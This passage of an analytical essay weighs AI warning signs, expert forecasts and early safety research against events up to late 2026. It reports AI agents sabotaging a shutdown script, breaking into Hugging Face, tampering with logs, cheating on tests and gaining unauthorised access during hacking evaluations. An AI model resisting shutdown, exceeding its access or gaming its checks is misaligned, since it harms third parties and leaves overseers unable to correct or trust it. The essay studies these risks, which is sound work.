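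This improves on a simple list, because the arrows state why a sign should mean anything. The method also draws on psychologists and biologists as well as computer scientists, and asks each of them only about what they know. To illustrate it, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about the obstacles to human-level AI, but they drew the map themselves and called it far from definitive. They suggested tracking three abilities:

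- forming abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine;
- storing and reusing memories flexibly;
- reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as other people's intentions.

These signs would have been hard to use. The map put abstract representations before grammar and mathematical reasoning, but GPT-3 was already writing grammatical English when the article appeared. Either the network had acquired such representations without anyone announcing it, or it did not need them. A laboratory can publish a test score immediately, but finding out how a network represents an idea can take years of further research, so even an important sign of this kind may come to light after the abilities it was supposed to predict.

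Cremer and Whittlestone saw some of the difficulties with using canaries as early warnings. They recommended a low bar for what counts as a canary, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. They also warned that a good map of milestones might help developers advance faster. They pointed out that the idea assumes a delay between the sign and what follows, which might be very short in some cases.

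### "Ample time" for off-switches

Etzioni wrote that once a canary fell, people would have "ample time" to build robust off-switches and settle on red lines for AI before it reached human level. In the terms used earlier, he claimed that *T* − *W*, the time between the sign and the danger, would comfortably exceed the lead time *L*.

If the dialogue sign came in November 2022, four years had passed by December 2026. General AI had not clearly arrived by then, so Etzioni may still turn out to be right. But no robust off-switch was ready either. A company can stop the computers that run its models, but a robust switch has to work even when a system has a reason to avoid it and some means of doing so. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested OpenAI's model o3 and found that it sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers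 in Oxford and at DeepMind had published work on interruptible machines in 2016, so developing a robust off-switch has already taken at least ten years.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in separate sandboxes. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. They first worked out how to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat. Some tried to tamper with logs, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A month earlier, Stanford HAI had publicised research in which two coding agents working together did worse than one alone.

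The agents got around limits that a leading laboratory had set, and the episode lasted for days. They did not defeat an off-switch in any sense Etzioni would have recognised, but an off-switch is useful only if someone notices in time that it is needed.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found one case, from January 2026, only in August, after a July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

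Delays like this need a term in the formula. Let *D* be the time between a sign's appearance and the point at which the people who must act recognise it. Waiting is then safe only if

*W* + *D* + *L* ≤ *T*.

Suppose a warning sign appears six years before the danger, and a safety measure takes five years to build. If everyone recognises the sign at once, the measure will be ready a year early, but if they argue about the sign's wording for two years before starting work, it will be a year late. Etzioni's signs are worded so loosely that a two-year argument is easy to imagine.

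METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how far work on control had progressed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

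That is a poor position from which to wait, because the models' limits were the thing most likely to change. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, which would shorten the delay that Etzioni was relying on.

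### Whether anyone acted on a sign

The White House did not visibly respond to the milestones its council had recorded. Transfer learning and the merging of methods had both arrived by November 2020, but that month's White House guidance still left out general AI. President Biden's order on reporting came almost three years later, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to the technology. The council had not specified any action to take when a milestone was reached, so no official failed to carry out an instruction.

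Etzioni seems not to have announced that his dialogue canary, one of the warning signs he had named, had appeared, but he did act on a danger he considered closer. In October 2020 he told Etchemendy that convincing forgeries put "the fabric of reality" under siege, and in 2024 he launched TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that offered a free tool for detecting political deepfakes. That is consistent with his view that present harms should come first, but in his article he had promised work on off-switches and red lines.

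Hinton and Aaronson did change course because what language models could do surprised them, but neither had named a warning sign beforehand. Neither the council's list nor Etzioni's mentioned anything like the Hugging Face break-in, yet one of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". OpenAI responded by publishing its own findings and giving outsiders access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at the company for a total of six days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters that OpenAI had not disclosed.

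The clearest case of someone acting on a warning sign named in advance came after 2020. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy requiring stricter safeguards for models with particular capabilities. In May 2025 it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give real help to someone making a biological or similar weapon. Unlike Etzioni and the council, the company had decided beforehand who would act and what they would do. It also treated uncertainty about whether the sign had appeared as sufficient reason to act.

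But companies can change the warning signs they set for themselves, and Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between its first and second risk reports. The change may have been an improvement, since models had come so close to full marks on the company's best tests of this ability that the tests could no longer measure it. In November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

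METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other confidential data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Even the people at METR and Anthropic who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

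## Forecasts with dates: expert surveys, tournaments and a public scorecard

A forecast that names an event and a year is easier to score than a loosely worded warning sign, because people can argue for years about whether the sign has appeared. From 2012 onwards, several groups collected large numbers of dated forecasts from AI researchers, and both sides of the dispute over timing quoted the results.

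### The early polls

The median dates in Bostrom's TED talk came from a questionnaire described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers wrote to about 550 people: participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies. The median dates for a machine able to do most human jobs were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

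The response rate was about 65% among people from the general AI conferences, 29% among the most cited authors and 10% among members of the Greek association. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They followed up with 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers. Those answers gave no sign that people who hadn't replied expected later dates, but three are too few to show much.

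It is too early to score the poll's main forecasts. No such machine existed in 2022, but the forecast gave only a 10% chance that one would, so its absence doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Events have partly answered another of the poll's questions, which asked what research approaches would contribute most and let respondents choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Large neural networks, trained on huge datasets with fast hardware, then produced most of the progress of the following decade.

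In March 2016, Etzioni ran his own poll, asking 193 AAAI fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense of the word. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

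The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They pointed out that the same figures would support a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also noted that, of the most cited authors who answered Bostrom's poll, more than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. Only 29 of the most cited authors had replied.

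Dafoe and Russell were right about the limits of Etzioni's poll, which asked experts how far off they thought superintelligence was but not how long it would take to prepare. As a forecast, though, the poll has held up so far. All 80 respondents expected no superintelligence within the first ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without one. The next answer option covers the years until 2041.

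### Thirty-two milestones

A poll with nearer dates is more useful because people can learn from it sooner. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) ran one in May and June 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They asked about human-level AI and also about when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each milestone question went to a random subset of the respondents, sometimes as few as 24.

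Respondents also judged something close to a prematurity claim. After reading an excerpt from Russell's argument about why very advanced AI could be dangerous, 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on this problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Their answers don't show whether they thought the work came too early or just disliked the topic. But nearly half of respondents wanted society to give more priority to safety research in general, and only about one in nine wanted less.

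In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the experts' milestone forecasts and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% range. They had been almost sure that a machine would by then beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds, but none had.

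He was much less impressed by a repeat of the survey in the summer of 2022, which drew 738 researchers. Nine milestones came early and none late, and eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, the program Pluribus had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT, released less than four months after the survey closed, met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

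The two surveys differ less than they seem to. The earliest median date in the 2022 list was 2024, so none of those forecasts could have been late when Alexander marked them. The result for 2016 depends on which average is used. Alexander used a median that put a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it happened. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves, which puts the essay in 2026. By their figures, speech transcription and answers to simple factual questions also came early, and only Angry Birds, the strategy game StarCraft and laundry were clearly overdue at the start of 2023. The experts of 2016 were too cautious about language and too hopeful about robots and video games, which a tally of six against six doesn't show.

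The table brings a selection up to date, using Alexander's forecast years.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Done in 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2026 | 2025 | Done in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | Done by 2023 |
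| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Done in late 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Done in 2026, if people may choose the theorems |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2020 | 2025 | Apparently not done, though DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Apparently not done |
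| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 | 2027 | Not done |

The 2022 forecasts for StarCraft and Angry Birds are now late as well. Lack of interest may be part of the reason. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year "if they chose to". DeepMind stopped competing at StarCraft after 2019, and no large laboratory seems to have spent much on Angry Birds. The lack of a champion AI is therefore weak evidence that a task is too hard for machines. Laundry is better evidence, because several well-funded robotics companies are trying to automate it.

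### Two forecasts about mathematics

The Putnam is an annual exam for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems worth 10 points each. Most entrants score very little. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the best student. That exam was almost a year old, and the model could make far more attempts than a student can in six hours. But in December a system from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems on the new exam, though it took longer than the time allowed.

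AI reached the milestone at the end of 2025, unless the time limit is enforced. The 2016 respondents had expected this to take 35 years, but it took nine. The 2022 respondents were much closer, expecting five years when it took three. Google announced Minerva, a language model that was surprisingly good at competition mathematics, while the 2022 survey was open. That may have helped some respondents, though the survey results are not enough to confirm this.

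The milestone on theorems is harder to score. The full wording required a machine to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". Alexander's summary leaves out both phrases. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 easily meets the standard of difficulty, 40 years before the date forecast in 2016 and 11 years before the date forecast in 2022. But Bernhard Riemann posed the problem, so the proof does not show that a machine can pick a theorem worth proving, and the milestone remains open under its full wording.

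The experts still overestimated how long one of the hardest tasks would take. When the survey team repeated the exercise in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, they added a question about solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set that includes the Riemann hypothesis. It was among the six tasks, out of 39, that respondents thought would probably take more than ten years, but it took three.

These forecasts came from small groups. In 2016, only 45 people gave dates for the Putnam and 31 for the theorems. Most were machine learning specialists, and they may have given little thought to how a machine would do mathematics. Both are reasons for caution about all of these forecasts, including the ones that came true.

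### 2061 or 2138

In 2016 the survey team asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked most respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the averaged forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. They asked the others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2138.

The order of those dates makes little sense. Let *T*<sub>tasks</sub> be the year when machines can do every task, and *T*<sub>jobs</sub> the year when they can do every job. Jobs consist of tasks, so

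*T*<sub>jobs</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>tasks</sub>.

The forecast for jobs should therefore have been 2061 or earlier, but it was 77 years after that. Nobody knows exactly why. Respondents asked about jobs had first estimated when particular occupations, such as surgeon, would be automated, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. They expected the job of AI researcher to last especially long, with average estimates ranging from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America. Grace and colleagues also note that only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

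Smaller changes in how the question was asked also had large effects. In 2023, some respondents were asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance that it would arrive by particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. This difference suggests that respondents did not have settled views.

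The survey produced both 2138 and 2061, so people could quote the later date to argue for putting off a safety measure or the earlier one to argue for adopting it sooner. Its 10% date for machines that do every task was 2025. A few months after the researchers answered, the White House science advisers called general AI "very unlikely" before October 2036. The advisers could not have used the survey, which was not yet published, but it suggests that machine-learning researchers as a group were less sure than the advisers thought.

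The forecast date for machines being able to do every task also barely moved between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), although GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in those years. A separate poll in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022), also gave 2060, for machines able to do almost every human task. In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date moved to 2047. Many researchers could have read the papers on language models years earlier, but the average opinion shifted only after the public had a product to try.

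Alexander tested whether forecast dates recede as time passes by dividing the number of years a date moved later by the number of years between surveys. The ratio is 0 if the date stays fixed and 1 if the event always stays the same distance away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for the 32 milestones moved three years later, a ratio of 0.5. The date for AI doing every task moved one year earlier, while the date for AI doing every job moved from 2138 to 2164, a ratio above 4. In the 2023 survey, the date for every job moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Forecasts this unstable are a poor basis for deciding when to start safety work.

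### Tournaments

Skilled forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on one test of mathematics. In August 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt published the results of a contest in which they predicted AI scores on several tests, including MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems for high-school students. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022 Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50%, close to what the forecasters had expected three years later.

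The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting political and economic questions, and 80 specialists, many of them in AI or other fields of risk. They forecast alone, then in teams, and had to explain their reasons to people who disagreed. In 2025 the institute reviewed the questions that had come due. An AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%.

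The participants also underestimated progress on MATH and two other tests of language models, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the 2.3% forecast. The superforecasters were further off than the specialists on all of them. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' general skill did not carry over to AI. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and how much participants worried about human extinction, so accurate short-term benchmark forecasts don't show whose long-term fears to trust.

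Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts by thousands of volunteers, has a better record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's AI forecasts beat a simple statistical rule, though by a smaller margin than its forecasts in general. The site may have picked harder questions about AI, so this does not prove that AI is unusually unpredictable.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, says that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". That fits the results on language and mathematics but not those on robots. Almost no forecasts of general AI can be checked yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, but that the field had too few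 resolved forecasts to show which method to trust. The methods also draw on some of the same information, since survey respondents and market bettors see the same new AI models.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks instead published his own forecasts and marked them in public. His table of 1 January 2018, *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), began from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He later explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that he was reacting to hype, including fears that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. For each event he gave an earliest year, a latest year or both, or wrote that it would not happen in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. He promised annual updates until then.

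| Event | Brooks's forecast in 2018 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and other limits | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, with remote staff on call |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in an area | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
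| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned ten by the end of 2026 |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration |
| A robot that helps elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one of these |
| Popular press stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | The era did not end |
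| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts large language models |

Brooks's predictions about robots have been right, and if anything too hopeful. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a July 2026 update, he complained that companies film their humanoids on sets made to look like homes, with wide clear walkways and nobody else around. He speaks from experience, because he co-founded a company that has sold 55 million cleaning robots. He now runs another robotics company, so he also has an interest in criticising rivals.

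His record on taxis depends heavily on a category he added in January 2025, called "hemming and hawing". It covers events that seem to have happened early but in a form that nobody had promised. He argues that in 2018 "driverless" meant that the car drove itself, whereas Waymo has staff who respond when a car asks for help and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. He therefore does not accept that Waymo's service in San Francisco arrived eight years before his date of 2032.

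The remote staff make a difference. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent the staff so many requests for confirmation that replies slowed down, and stationary cars blocked busy streets. The cost of staff also affects how fast a service can spread. One estimate put the fleet in August 2025 at about 1,800 cars (800 of them in San Francisco), which is a real business but a tiny share of American taxis.

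Still, Brooks's 2018 table did not mention remote staff, and he compared the service he had in mind to existing Uber and taxi services. Passengers in San Francisco can now get much the same service from a car with nobody at the wheel. A city deciding on safety rules or retraining drivers would consider driverless taxis to have arrived. Almost any sceptical forecast can survive if the forecaster may decide afterwards that a success took the wrong form.

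Brooks does not apply the allowance consistently. In July 2026, he decided to count taxis that rely on remote help in his forecast about 50 cities, which made the forecast more likely to fail. He still expects it to hold, because Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to 50 during 2027 to prove it wrong. Under the same rule, he would have had to mark his 2032 forecast wrong.

Brooks does not count a taxi that works in an unexpected way against his predictions, but he does give himself credit for a breakthrough that came in an unexpected form. He had predicted a "next big thing" *beyond* deep learning, and he counts ChatGPT and its relatives as a success, even though he explains in the same scorecard that they are deep networks. His prediction was right about when something big would come but wrong about where it would come from.

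Brooks has been least reliable on the course of deep learning. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest, might be "just around the corner" (reported in Hiltzik, 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*). Over the next three years investment grew enormously, and AI went from writing short programs to proving famous conjectures. His rule about slow adoption works for machines that someone must build, certify and deploy in messy streets and homes, but it works poorly for software that millions of people can open in a browser on the day of its release. In 2018 it would have been reasonable to conclude from his table that rules for household robots could wait, but not that rules for language models could, because the table did not mention them.

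"Not before" forecasts also have a built-in advantage, because they stay right if the event never happens. Most of the seven forecasts that Brooks marked early in July 2026 passed because progress had been so slow. A forecast that something will happen by a given year is a stricter test. Brooks had expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now says that this forecast is "in grave danger" of failing.

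### Promises and alarms that fell due

Forecasts of fast progress should be checked too. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars, most of them made in or around 2017 by senior executives, whose promises also help to sell cars and shares. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018. In January 2026 he reported that none of the 18 had come true, even late. He collected them to illustrate hype, so they are not a fair sample of what the industry believed, and he applied his own strict definition of self-driving. Even so, 18 failures out of 18 is far worse than the mixed record of the researchers who answered surveys anonymously.

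Musk made some of the boldest forecasts. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's service in Austin began in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. In 2014 he warned of serious danger from AI within ten years. That period ended 20 months before the attack on Hugging Face, which was alarming but hurt nobody. Both forecasts were too early, which suggests that he generally expects technology to arrive sooner than it does. His dates are therefore a poor reason to hurry the measures he proposed, whatever their merit.

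Hinton made a similar mistake about medicine. In November 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. Software can read many kinds of scan well, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. If medical schools had acted on his confident forecast, patients would now face longer waits.

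Forecasts that proved too early go back to the beginning of the field, and the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their sources, gives a reason to be cautious about such collections. About 70% of the forecasts in one of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people whom a single interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012, so its patterns may reflect the habits of a few circles more than those of experts in general.

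In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The 50 years ended in 2022, so a majority had been too optimistic. The statistician I. J. Good made a bolder guess in 1962, that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

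Other famous examples are less reliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, but people still cite the quote to show how foolish the field used to be. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong and claimed that a robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

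This history was the White House council's reason for discounting early dates for general AI. Muehlhauser's account, published a month before the council's report, suggests that the lesson was out of date. Optimism about general AI was greatest from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts said it was achievable in the medium term, and the boom of the 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Moving the 2016 forecasts for the Putnam or for publishable theorems to later dates, to allow for the overoptimism of the 1960s, would have made them even less accurate.

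## Safety research begun early, and what carried over

Some safety research from 2014–2018 is now old enough to test Michael Littman's objection that nobody can design safeguards for a machine without knowing how it will work. The test is fair because most safety researchers of the time did not have in mind large language models, the systems that came to matter most.

### The agendas of 2016

In June 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of problems they considered "ready for experimentation today". They wrote about accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind and the system does something harmful instead. They set superintelligence aside because they thought it led to needless speculation.

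"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated five problems with an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean (unsafe exploration), or use habits that were harmless in an office on a factory floor (distributional shift). The fifth problem, scalable oversight, is how to supervise the robot when nobody has time to check everything it does.

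The Future of Humanity Institute sent the White House four topics that summer, two of which were also on this list. The questions below follow the institute's definitions, as MIRI quotes them.

| Topic | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | How can a system behave as intended when people rarely check its work? | A robot should bin a sweet wrapper but keep a lost phone, and its owner cannot rule on every object |
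| Interruptibility | How can people stop a system without giving it a reason to resist? | A robot whose owner keeps carrying it in from the rain learns to avoid going outside, or to avoid its owner |
| Reward hacking | How can designers prevent a system from taking its objective too literally? | A robot that earns points for cleaning up makes messes so that it can clean them |
| Value learning | How can a system work out what people want when they do not always act on it? | Someone plans to eat salad, passes a bakery and buys a doughnut |

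None of these questions assumes a particular design. Littman could have accepted all of them, since he had said his objection did not apply to scoping out the possibilities. A harder test is whether anyone produced a method that still worked once the design of AI changed.

### From backflips to chat assistants

One method did. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and earns a numerical reward when it does well. Someone has to write the formula for the reward, and nobody knows a formula for a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge the results instead:

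1. A simulated robot moves about, at first almost at random.
2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices.
4. The robot trains to score well with the reward model, and the person compares new clips.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, *R*<sub>1</sub> or *R*<sub>2</sub>. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

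*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*R*<sub>2</sub> − *R*<sub>1</sub>)).

If the first clip scores 3 and the second scores 1, the model predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose the first. When people choose differently, training adjusts the scores. On the standard robot tasks, people made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, or less than an hour in total. The backflip also took about an hour of human time.

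Concern about safety helped advance an existing idea. Christiano and colleagues gave safety as a reason for the work, citing both Bostrom and the 2016 list, but they also cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings. They described their contribution as making this approach work for much harder tasks.

The method had a weakness from the start. When OpenAI announced it, the company described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping.

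Moving the method to language took several attempts. Christiano tried it on a language model in mid-2017, but the results were too poor to pursue. Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that a model could learn to continue a text in a chosen style from very little human feedback. Summarising went less well, because the models became "smart copiers" that mostly copied sentences from the original. As the researchers let a model drift further from its starting point, it earned more reward but its writing became less natural.

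By 2022 OpenAI had a version of training from human feedback that worked for customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked GPT-3's outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

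OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Training methods have kept changing since. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on people's comparisons without reinforcement learning. The part of the work on backflips and Atari games that lasted was the idea of asking people which of two results is better and training on the answers.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that control research is useless until people know how advanced AI will work, but much weaker evidence that early research can control a superintelligence. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had matched their models to the preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves, rather than to "human values". The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and the models usually obeyed harmful instructions. The researchers also acknowledged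 that they were not directly addressing problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. Few people can judge which of two long proofs is better, although almost anyone can compare two backflips.

### Whether it also sped AI up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI to do what people want, which also makes the AI easier to sell. In early 2023 Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. Habryka thought RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained simply to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would soon have discovered how good language models were anyway.

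Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users that February. He believed Microsoft had trained it without the method, but he was relying on another commenter's guess.

If early safety research made chat assistants usable, it also helped start the race to build them. The research deserves less credit and blame if training models by imitation would have worked as well.

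The two men did put numbers on the harm. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka's guess was 8 to 16 weeks. Let *a* be the time by which early research brought a useful safety technique forward, and *s* the time by which it brought the danger forward. The research gained time overall if

*a* > *s*.

Even on Habryka's figures, bringing the technique forward by four months would have been enough. However, nobody has measured *a*, and it counts only if the technique helps against the danger in question. Habryka also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race that would make AI harder to regulate, an effect that a count of weeks leaves out.

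### Reward hacking, then and now

In 2016 the examples of reward hacking were mostly curiosities. Amodei and colleagues mentioned a circuit that an evolutionary program had designed to keep time, but that worked instead as a radio, picking up signals from a nearby computer. Later that year OpenAI showed a program playing a boat-racing game that rewarded hitting targets. The program ignored the race and circled a lagoon, where its boat caught fire as it hit the same targets repeatedly.

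Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking "to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". Ten years later, companies and governments measure it routinely. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the newest models, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, the highest rate among the 20 models.

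Reward hacking did become common as AI advanced, but differences between models complicate the 2016 prediction. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models did not do so more often. AISI thinks training strongly affects how often a model cheats.

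The consequences have grown, though. In one AISI test, a setup error made the task impossible. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and the attempt set off a security alert.

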